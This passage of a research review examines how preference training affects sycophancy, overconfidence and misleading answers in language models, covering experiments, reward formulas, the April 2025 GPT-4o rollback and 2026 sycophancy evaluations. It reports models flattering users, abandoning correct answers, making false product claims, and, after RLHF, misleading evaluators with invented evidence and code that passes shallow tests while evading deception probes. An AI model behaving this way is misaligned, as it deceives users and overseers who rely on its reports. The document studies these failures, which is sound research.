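That contrast does not isolate the effect of preference optimisation, because Meta's further training of the Instruct versions included several rounds of supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO. Either could have made the difference, and Africa and Mani did not test a version of Llama that had been through supervised fine-tuning alone.

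The experiment also differs from Sharma and colleagues' work because it measures how models respond to consistency training after researchers have deliberately made them sycophantic. The dispute is about how preference optimisation changes an ordinary model. An average close to zero could mean that the Instruct models resisted the change. It could also mean that they were already so sycophantic after the first step that they had little room to get worse, or that increases in some runs cancelled out decreases in others.

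Tülu 3, which also started from the Llama 3.1 base models, would allow a better test. Applying the same two steps to its versions from before and after DPO would show whether DPO adds any protection beyond supervised fine-tuning.

One of the control experiments is more directly relevant to preference optimisation because it used a recent reward model trained on preference comparisons. Africa and Mani used Skywork-Reward-V2, from the same family of reward models that Amazon used for Rufus-Air, to select replies from the already sycophantic models, then fine-tuned the models on those replies. This also amplified sycophancy, so the reward model favoured agreement strongly enough to reinforce it in these models, at least on problems about divisors.

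Africa and Mani attribute the amplification to the step in which a method selects or scores replies, because imitating a single unselected reply did not cause it. Their results fit this explanation only loosely. Imitating a revised reply involves one draft and one revision, with no choice between candidates, yet it raised sycophancy more than picking the most probable of three replies. The instruction to review and improve the draft may have encouraged more validation and praise.

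### Agreement in 2026 models

Current assistants still abandon correct answers when users push back. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes research by University College London for UNESCO in which users repeatedly disputed correct answers about climate science. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, from around 90%. When a model switched to a wrong answer, it usually did so at the first mild objection.

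Schwardmann reports in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) that leading models are measurably sycophantic but are not becoming more so. A single release can still be more sycophantic than the trend suggests, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update was in 2025 before the company withdrew it.

Neither study shows which stage of training is responsible, and research on the internal workings of finished models has the same limitation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that models agreed more with a claim beginning "I believe" than with the same claim beginning "They believe", and that the user's opinion overrode learned knowledge in the models' deeper layers. A model can therefore have learned the right answer and still not give it. Running the same analysis on models before and after preference optimisation would show whether that step strengthens the override.

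System prompts can suppress much of a model's sycophancy. Clubic's *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* describes a test by Lorenzo de la Loza and Vijay Madisetti of eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with users who expressed delusions. A system prompt that forbade agreeing just to please the user reduced confirmation of the delusions by 73.8%, and adding an instruction to check each reply for sycophancy brought the reduction to 77%. Clubic attributes the sycophancy to RLHF, but the experiment didn't test that explanation because it changed only the prompts.

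### Confidence before and after training

A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

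The best-known comparison is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). On questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice, exam-style questions in many subjects, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the pretrained model and 7.4 after further training.

These results are old, and the baseline was the pretrained model, so supervised fine-tuning could account for some of the change. Confidence here meant the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter, which a user of a chat assistant never sees.

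Much of the damage to such probabilities may be easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but that raising the sampling temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. Temperature flattens a distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling. With two options at 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2.5 gives 71% and 29%. If one setting corrects most of the error, training has mainly exaggerated the model's confidence without harming its ability to distinguish likely answers from unlikely ones.

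Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state how likely their answers were to be correct. The stated figures were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the error. So an assistant with poorly calibrated token probabilities, like GPT-4, won't necessarily sound overconfident.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

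Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, examined whether reward models encourage overconfident wording. When they added stated confidence scores to existing replies, reward models tended to prefer high confidence whether or not the reply was good. They also found that models trained with RLHF stated higher confidence than their supervised counterparts, a closer comparison than OpenAI's. The reward models' preference for high confidence could explain this difference.

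Two corrections were tested on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The first adds comparisons to the reward model's training data in which a good reply with high stated confidence ranks above the same reply with low confidence, and a bad reply with low confidence ranks above the same reply with high confidence. This trains the reward model to score confidence according to the quality of the answer.

The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during PPO:

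adjusted reward = reward + w × (reward − recent average reward) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Here w sets the strength of the adjustment. If the recent average is 2 and w is 0.5, a reply that scores 3 and states 90% confidence gets 3.2, while one that scores 1 with the same confidence gets 0.8. With 10% confidence, the weaker reply would get 1.2. Both corrections reduced calibration error compared with ordinary PPO and kept accuracy similar.

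The second correction uses the reward as a proxy for correctness, so it rewards confidence in a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly. It also gives the dialogue model no incentive to report intermediate confidence honestly. Because the adjustment is linear in stated confidence, the model maximises expected reward by claiming 100% whenever the reply is likely to score above average and 0% whenever it is likely to score below. The KL penalty and limited training may prevent such extremes in practice.

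Developers can reward calibration directly when a program can check the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted from the reward a penalty equal to the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.30 when it always gives its confidence as 100% and 0.21 when it always gives 70%, the figure that minimises the penalty. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, calibration error was 0.03 with this penalty and 0.37 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and the penalty did not reduce accuracy.

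This result is important for 2026 training recipes because it shows that training can make models overconfident even without human raters. A checker that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one never penalises a confident guess. But the remedy requires answers that can be checked, so it cannot be applied directly to advice about a job or a relationship.

Models from 2025 already differed greatly in how readily they declined to answer. OpenAI (2025), in *Why language models hallucinate*, compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

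| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model was two points less accurate but made about a third as many errors. The two models differ in far more than one training stage, so the comparison shows only that a developer can greatly reduce confident guessing. Outsiders cannot repeat the GPT-4 comparison on current models because companies do not release the supervised versions of their leading assistants.

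Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, compares a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, with its Instruct version on 500 school mathematics problems. After each answer, the model received an external confidence figure and had to state its own confidence. The Instruct model reported the external figure when told that it must. When it was simply asked how confident it was, it answered 65% on average for an external figure of 25%, and its answers barely correlated with the figures it received. Cataneo attributes this to RLHF and calls it resistance to safety signals.

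This is much weaker evidence than the experiments by Leng and colleagues. The results for low external figures include no base-model result for the plain question, so they cannot show that RLHF caused the Instruct model's behaviour. Each problem was also paired with low, medium and high external figures in turn, regardless of whether the answer was right, so a model that ignored them may have been behaving sensibly. When told to choose the lower of two values, the Instruct model did so, but the base model reported 90% even though the external figure was 27%.

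In this comparison, calibration error fell from 0.65 in the base model to 0.28 in the Instruct version, whereas GPT-4's calibration worsened. The improvement may partly reflect better mathematics, since a model that is always confident becomes better calibrated if it gets more answers right.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

Sycophancy and overconfidence make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could unintentionally have this effect. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks and asked people to judge whether each output was correct.

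The first task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The model chose an answer and argued for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems that the model solved by writing code. Evaluators had between three and ten minutes per item, too little to study a long passage or a complicated program. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure accuracy separately from the evaluators' approval.

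Evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after RLHF, but the models were no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 points on the programs.

On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence and with consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. On the programming task, it wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try, and its code was harder to read.

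Accuracy did not improve, which is evidence against the explanation that training corrected the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. That would have raised the false positive rate without making any answer more deceptive. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are wrong both before and after training, and that evaluators accept 20 of the wrong ones before and 32 after. Evaluators then miss 12 more errors, although the total is unchanged. Training could still have replaced easy-to-spot errors with hard-to-spot ones on different questions, but evaluators would accept just as many wrong answers.

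The time limit is a more serious objection. Evaluators would probably have caught many more mistakes with an hour per item, and companies can pay for slower checking or give raters tools. The models were also small by current standards, and both tasks made a convincing wrong answer easier to produce than a right one. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can make errors more convincing when checking is hard and rushed, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

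Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with probes of the model's internal activations. Probes that worked on models deliberately built to deceive did not work on the models trained with RLHF. This is a concern for methods that subtract a probe's score from the reward, because a probe developed on artificial examples may miss behaviour that training produces unintentionally.

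### Claims that no longer follow beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures a related change. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. A liar's statements still depend on the truth, because the liar says the opposite of it. To capture this indifference, Liang and colleagues define a bullshit index:

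index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

The belief is the probability the model assigns to a statement in a separate multiple-choice question, and the claim is whether it asserts the statement to the user. An index near zero means claims closely follow beliefs or consistently reverse them, while an index near one means the two are almost unrelated.

For example, suppose a shopping assistant believes half of the products have a feature the customer wants. If it claims the feature for 90% of the products it believes have it and 10% of the rest, the correlation is 0.8 and the index is 0.2. If it claims the feature for all of the first group and 70% of the second, the correlation falls to about 0.42 and the index rises to about 0.58.

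Liang and colleagues tested an assistant that recommends products, before and after RLHF, using versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The products had a desired feature, lacked it or came with no information about it. The reward was based on simulated customers' immediate satisfaction, before they could discover what they had bought. After training, the index nearly doubled from about 0.38. The share of replies claiming that the feature was present rose from about 21% to 85% when the assistant had no information about it, and from about 12% to 68% when the product lacked it.

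These are among the largest before-and-after effects in the literature, and the setup helps to explain them. Good news makes a customer more satisfied at that moment, so the reward directly favoured false claims. The starting models could already hold a conversation, so the experiment measures the effect of an extra round of training in one kind of shop and cannot give a general rate for preference optimisation. Simulated customers may also be easier to please than people who have had a salesperson disappoint them before.

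The index has its own limitations. If training makes the assistant claim the feature almost every time, the claims hardly vary, so the correlation falls and the index rises even if the model's underlying probabilities are unchanged. The index would also rise if RLHF distorted the answers to the multiple-choice question, as the GPT-4 results suggest it might. Liang and colleagues argue against this second explanation, since the models' measured beliefs changed much less than their claims. The share of false claims is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on measuring what the model believes.

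## What raters and users prefer, and how the question put to them matters

If raters favour agreement or confident wording, reward models can learn to score such replies higher. Raters record which reply they prefer but rarely why, so researchers have to infer the reasons, either by analysing existing comparisons or by running experiments in which people judge replies that differ in one respect.

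### What existing comparisons reward

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, judging which reply was more truthful, more polite, closer to the user's beliefs and so on, or whether the two were similar. A logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

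Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 for a tie. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of the labels in place of the difference in reward. Each weight α estimates how much a feature helps a reply when the other features are equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

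No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs had one of the strongest effects, and authoritative wording and truthfulness also helped. Strong optimisation can still turn such a small preference into a large change in behaviour.

The estimate for matching a user's beliefs probably looks too strong next to the others. It adds together agreement with beliefs the user stated and agreement with beliefs the user only implied, because the regression could not reliably separate the two. It also includes agreement with users who were right. The regression controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it in 2023. So the analysis shows that raters liked agreement, but not how often they chose a false reply because it agreed with the user.

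Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, to test whether people prefer true replies to false ones. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions the average worker chose the false reply more than 35% of the time. Taking the majority vote of five workers reduced these errors.

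The workers were judging someone else's mistake, so if the author-coupling conjecture is right, the bias should be weaker here than among users who hold the belief themselves. Some workers may have found the false reply persuasive. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each false reply, and did not describe a similar search for the corrections. The 35% is therefore closer to a stress test than to an estimate of how often ordinary raters reward falsehoods.

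For 95% of the misconceptions tested, the reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a false reply to a correction that gave no explanation. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred it, but still chose the false reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

### Confident wording hides errors

Raters can only penalise the errors they notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers check 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rate their overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misreported source material lowered it much less.

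In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked a subset of the replies themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers had missed. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors, and more misreporting of source material, in authoritative replies than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious replies, partly because those replies were shorter and made fewer claims.

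Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't establish that tone raised the ratings. The cautious instruction also increased refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters' dislike of refusals may explain some of the correlation. The finding about missed errors is stronger, because Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of that analysis. But they knew the hypothesis when they checked the replies, and independent experts would have been a better standard.

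Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 Chat, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but it is weak because Command had also been trained on preference scores and the models differed in other ways. Leng and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing models before and after RLHF.

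The analyses of HH-RLHF and of assertive wording both date from 2023, and AI judges now do much of the rating, so the figures are weak evidence about the comparisons developers use in 2026.

### When an assistant takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested how affirmation affects users in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, published in full in *Science* in March 2026. Two experiments used written scenarios and the third used a live chat.

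The researchers chose four posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined being the poster and read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version rewritten to agree with the readers. In one experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In the other, they told participants that the reply came from either a person or an AI.

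In the live experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The system prompt told the model to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite way. The table shows the estimated effect of the affirming assistant compared with the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Scenarios, varied tone | Scenarios, varied source | Live chat |
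|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined apologising, acting to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. This may be partly because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

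Participants trusted the affirming assistant's competence and integrity 6–9% more. They trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A warm tone made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Changing an assistant's tone or labelling its advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to prevent the effect.

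None of the experiments had a neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of affirmation making people more stubborn from that of criticism making them more conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often read neutral replies as mild approval. In the live chat, the disapproving assistant was told to find fault whatever the user had done, but some participants may have been in the right, so a greater willingness to apologise isn't clearly an improvement. A better comparison would be an assistant that judged each conflict on its merits.

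The experiments measured intentions immediately after one exchange, and all participants were in the United States. Still, they give good evidence that an assistant changes how users see their own conflicts when it takes a side, and that users rate it more highly when it takes theirs. Training on such ratings would reward affirmation. The preference was modest in the live chat, where even the assistant that condemned participants' behaviour averaged about five out of seven for quality. It was also no stronger there than in the imagined scenarios. Under the author-coupling conjecture it might have been, but the experiments differ in too many ways to test the conjecture.

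### Clarifying questions make users check less

Some assistants, including OpenAI's deep research tool, now ask questions before they answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied what people do with the resulting answers. They gave 180 participants three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Every decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves.

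Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the others received a recommendation immediately. For each participant, the researchers had prepared in advance one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each failed to meet one. The recommendation followed any preference the assistant had asked about, and otherwise the computer picked an option at random.

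| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty replies where the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Need to double-check the reply (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

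The experiment suggests that asking questions made the recommendations suit people better. Participants asked for a change based on personal taste after 11% of replies with questions and 19% of replies without them. The experiment can't show whether questions make answers more accurate, because the researchers fixed the number of errors.

Participants who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but did not trust the assistant significantly more in general. The questions made them more likely to accept both correct and faulty replies, by similar amounts, so they were no better at telling the two apart. The difference in how often they named a fault could be due to chance.

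Among participants who were asked questions, 60% accepted a faulty reply unchanged when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. For instance, an assistant could respect someone's wish to install a lock themselves but recommend one that arrives a week too late. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. Seeing their own preference in the reply could have the same effect on participants, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

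Checking less is sensible if the answers are more likely to be right. At the acceptance rates in this experiment, questions would have to reduce the share of faulty replies by a quarter to keep users from accepting more faulty replies than before. A reduction that large is plausible for ambiguous requests but unlikely for clear ones. The participants were not making real purchases or journeys, and might have checked more carefully if they had been.

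### What a rater cannot see in a single reply

Shaikh and colleagues suggested that judging one reply at a time puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage. Suppose that 60% of the people who send a request mean one thing and 40% mean another. A direct answer to the more common meaning helps 60% of them, whereas a good question followed by the right answer helps everyone. But a rater who has the more common meaning in mind and sees only the next message will probably prefer the direct answer. If all such raters do, the direct answer wins 60% of comparisons, even if every other rater prefers the question. The mild penalty on questions in UltraFeedback fits this explanation but may have other causes.

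Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judged a clarifying question by the answer it led to. They used short factual questions for which human annotators had found several acceptable answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. When the model asked a clarifying question, a simulated user replied and the model then answered. They scored the clarifying question by the share of users who got the answer they wanted, and scored a direct answer the same way. Ties went to the direct answer.

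In the example above, the clarifying question would score 100% and the direct answer 60%. If everyone had meant the same thing, both would score 100% and the direct answer would win the tie. Raters can therefore use the same rule to reward useful questions and discourage needless ones.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on comparisons labelled this way, and compared them with models trained on conventional single-reply labels. The new labels improved F1, which here measures how well answers match what different users wanted, by 4–5%, and made models about 3% more accurate at deciding whether a question was needed. The gains are modest, but they support the single-turn explanation because the main change was the labelling.

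The simulated users knew exactly which answer they wanted and always cooperated if the question was relevant, whereas real people may not know how to answer, or may give up. To keep models from learning the quirks of one simulator, Zhang, Knox and Choi used a small trained model as the user in training and GPT-4 in testing. But the method hasn't been shown to work with human users.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

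Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer tasks. To score a reply, they simulated several ways in which the conversation might continue and averaged the results:

reward of a reply = average over continuations of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

Task success measures how well the final result matches what the user wanted. The length penalty covers the text the user has to read and write, and a language model scores interactivity. A reply that asks a question can therefore earn credit for the better document or program that follows.

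GPT-4o-mini played a user who revealed their goal only gradually. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with several methods. The table shows results for the original model, the original model with a prompt that encouraged questions, and the model trained with online DPO, which generates new replies for comparison during training.

| | Original | Prompted to ask | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
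| Documents: word overlap with the target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs: share that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: share answered correctly | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: tokens written by the model per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |

The reported average gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative to the prompted model. The absolute gains were about two to four points, on tasks where the model still usually failed. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, as earlier models did under similar instructions. Interactivity rose by 46.3%, but this is less impressive because the training rewarded it directly.

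Wu and colleagues also trained versions with rewards based only on the immediate reply. These did worse on the document task than versions trained with rewards that took later turns into account, even when the immediate reward included efficiency and interactivity. This suggests that accounting for later turns helped, apart from the choice of what to measure.

They then asked 201 crowdworkers to write documents with either the new model or a conventionally trained one. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the new model, and people spent 10.4% less time on the task. Of these trials, this one gives the best evidence that the benefit extends to real users, at least for writing. It also shows that an assistant that asks more questions can save time overall.

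### Rewarding consequences

Even after a longer conversation, users may not be able to tell whether the advice was good. Cheng and colleagues' participants judged the assistant after eight rounds and still preferred the one that took their side. Zheng and colleagues' participants were more satisfied after answering the assistant's questions, even though its replies contained just as many errors. If developers only asked users to rate the whole conversation, they could reward affirmation, or questions that only make the assistant seem attentive.

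*RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, addresses this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. For example, a customer might be pleased to hear from a shopping assistant that a camera is waterproof, then learn that it isn't and give a lower rating. In Liang and colleagues' work on machine bullshit, the reward came before such a discovery, and training made false claims about products far more common.

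*RLHS* tested its method on three advisory tasks in simulation, and also in experiments with people. It reports that in both, users ended up better off than when models were trained on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction remained high. This suggests that developers can train models to give honest advice and still satisfy users.

Such a method depends on predicting consequences correctly. It is easy to simulate whether a camera is waterproof, but much harder to simulate whether an apology will repair a friendship. A simulator trained on people's usual assumptions might reward the advice most people expect to work. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may be inadequate for situations with many stages. The method is therefore least reliable for the kind of personal advice Cheng and colleagues studied.

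### When users want a direct answer

Raters are sometimes right to prefer direct answers. Someone who asks for a restaurant may want three suggestions immediately and be happy to reject two. An assistant can also state its assumption and let the user correct it, or answer both meanings of an ambiguous request in a few lines. Zhang, Knox and Choi's labelling method didn't fairly test answers that cover several meanings, because each direct answer could contain only one interpretation. Comparing clarifying questions with short answers of this kind would be a stricter test of whether asking is worthwhile.

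Answering an assistant's questions seems to take little extra effort when the questions are good. Zheng and colleagues' participants rated the extra effort at 2.8 out of seven, but they only had to choose between two options, and the researchers had selected the most useful questions in advance. The researchers didn't report how long people took to answer, so the shorter reading time may not have saved time overall. An assistant that repeats itself or asks about irrelevant details would be more tiresome.

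A more serious gap is that none of these trials measured the effect on privacy. Shaikh and colleagues warned that more questions could draw out sensitive information. CollabLLM's reward penalises the length of an exchange but not the sensitivity of its contents, so training on it would encourage a model to ask for a medical history whenever the details slightly improved the result. Developers could add a penalty for requesting sensitive information, but they would first need to learn from real users which questions are unwelcome.

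## Reports and logs from deployed assistants

Experiments with small models and recruited participants can show what causes a side effect, but not how often users of commercial assistants encounter it. Evidence on frequency comes from companies' reports about their own products and from a few large collections of real conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

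OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the much more detailed second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May.

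OpenAI's second account describes how the company updates ChatGPT. The company trains each new version with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning that uses several reward signals. These signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. Teams test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model.

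The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

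Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Even if those tests were sound, the changes could have made the model more sycophantic together, because reward gaps add up. Suppose that agreeing replies score 0.5 below corrections, and that each of two changes to the reward raises their relative score by 0.3. With either change alone, agreement still scores 0.2 lower and weak optimisation makes it rarer, but with both it scores 0.1 higher and becomes more common. OpenAI has not published the real figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened or whether the separate tests failed to measure sycophancy.

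In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a model would learn from ratings of single replies instead of comparisons between two, which is unusual but possible. He suspects that the policy over-optimised this reward because it was easier to raise than the others. His general rule, that reinforcement learning always optimises the simplest of several rewards, is too strong because the weight of each reward also matters. But something similar happened with length, which reward models learned more readily than subtler signs of quality.

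Lambert also wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. People press thumbs-down out of frustration, but it is less obvious why they press thumbs-up. The author-coupling conjecture predicts more sycophancy when users rate replies to their own prompts, and Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects something similar. The episode is consistent with the conjecture, but it wasn't a test of it.

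### Why OpenAI released it, and what it changed

Before release, OpenAI tested the new model offline on abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

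Some experts who had spent time talking to GPT-4o said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time and had research under way on related problems, but its release process included no test for it. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

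The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated an assistant more highly when it took their side, so a test that counts approval can favour a more sycophantic model. Testing the new reward signal on matched pairs of agreeing and correcting replies might have exposed the problem before training.

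OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored it over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the negative impact. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised several changes to its release checks:

- It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good.
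- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other offline and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to let users choose from several default personalities.

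### How much one incident can prove

Restoring the earlier version brought back more balanced replies, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem. The rollback doesn't show which part, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. Lambert notes that the company had updated the system prompt as well as the model. Training the same model again without the thumbs signal would test that signal's effect directly, but OpenAI doesn't report such a run in either of its accounts. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment".

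Outsiders saw only the replies, so the explanation of what caused them depends on the company's word. Its account is more believable because it includes embarrassing details, such as the decision to launch despite testers' doubts. But a training error is also a more comfortable explanation than a deliberate attempt to make ChatGPT more engaging. Lambert reports that many people he respects suspected the latter. He disagrees, partly because people who train models' behaviour at several companies had told him they were not concerned with keeping users engaged, though readers cannot check those conversations either.

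The incident also lacks a supervised baseline, since both versions of GPT-4o had been through preference optimisation. If OpenAI is right, one reward signal had restrained sycophancy and another encouraged it. The choice of reward would then be decisive, which fits the mixed results of training experiments.

### What developers measure now

In mid-2025, Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's, and was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except OpenAI's o3. Both companies have since reported large improvements.

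Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version. In early A/B tests of GPT-5, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to preliminary figures in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to the fact-check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). Google has said that Gemini 3 is less sycophantic than its earlier models.

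Similar percentages can reflect different improvements, because the companies use different test conversations, definitions and judges. A sycophancy score can also fall because a developer has trained against the kinds of cases in its own test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes one such measure. An investigator model plays the user in about 3,200 sessions, two for each of some 1,600 scenarios. It can write the system prompt, invent tool results and restart the conversation. A separate judge model, Claude Mythos 5, scores every session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The judge counts any unprompted excess of praise, agreement or apology as sycophancy.

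The judge scores every session for sycophancy, even those about something else, such as a coding task, and the published figure is the average. If 5% of sessions invited flattery and a model scored six out of ten in each, those sessions would add only 0.3 to the average. Anthropic therefore warns that absolute scores are hard to interpret and mainly useful for comparing models. Opus 5 scored about the same as or lower than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. One of those models was also the judge, so an independent judge would make the comparison more convincing.

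Comparing system cards over time is harder still. According to Anthropic's published contents list, the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a separate set of sycophancy prompts as well as an automated audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit* gives 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios for the audit, so the audit has grown by about two-fifths. Anthropic reruns earlier models on the current version of the audit, and those comparisons are more reliable than comparisons of scores from successive cards.

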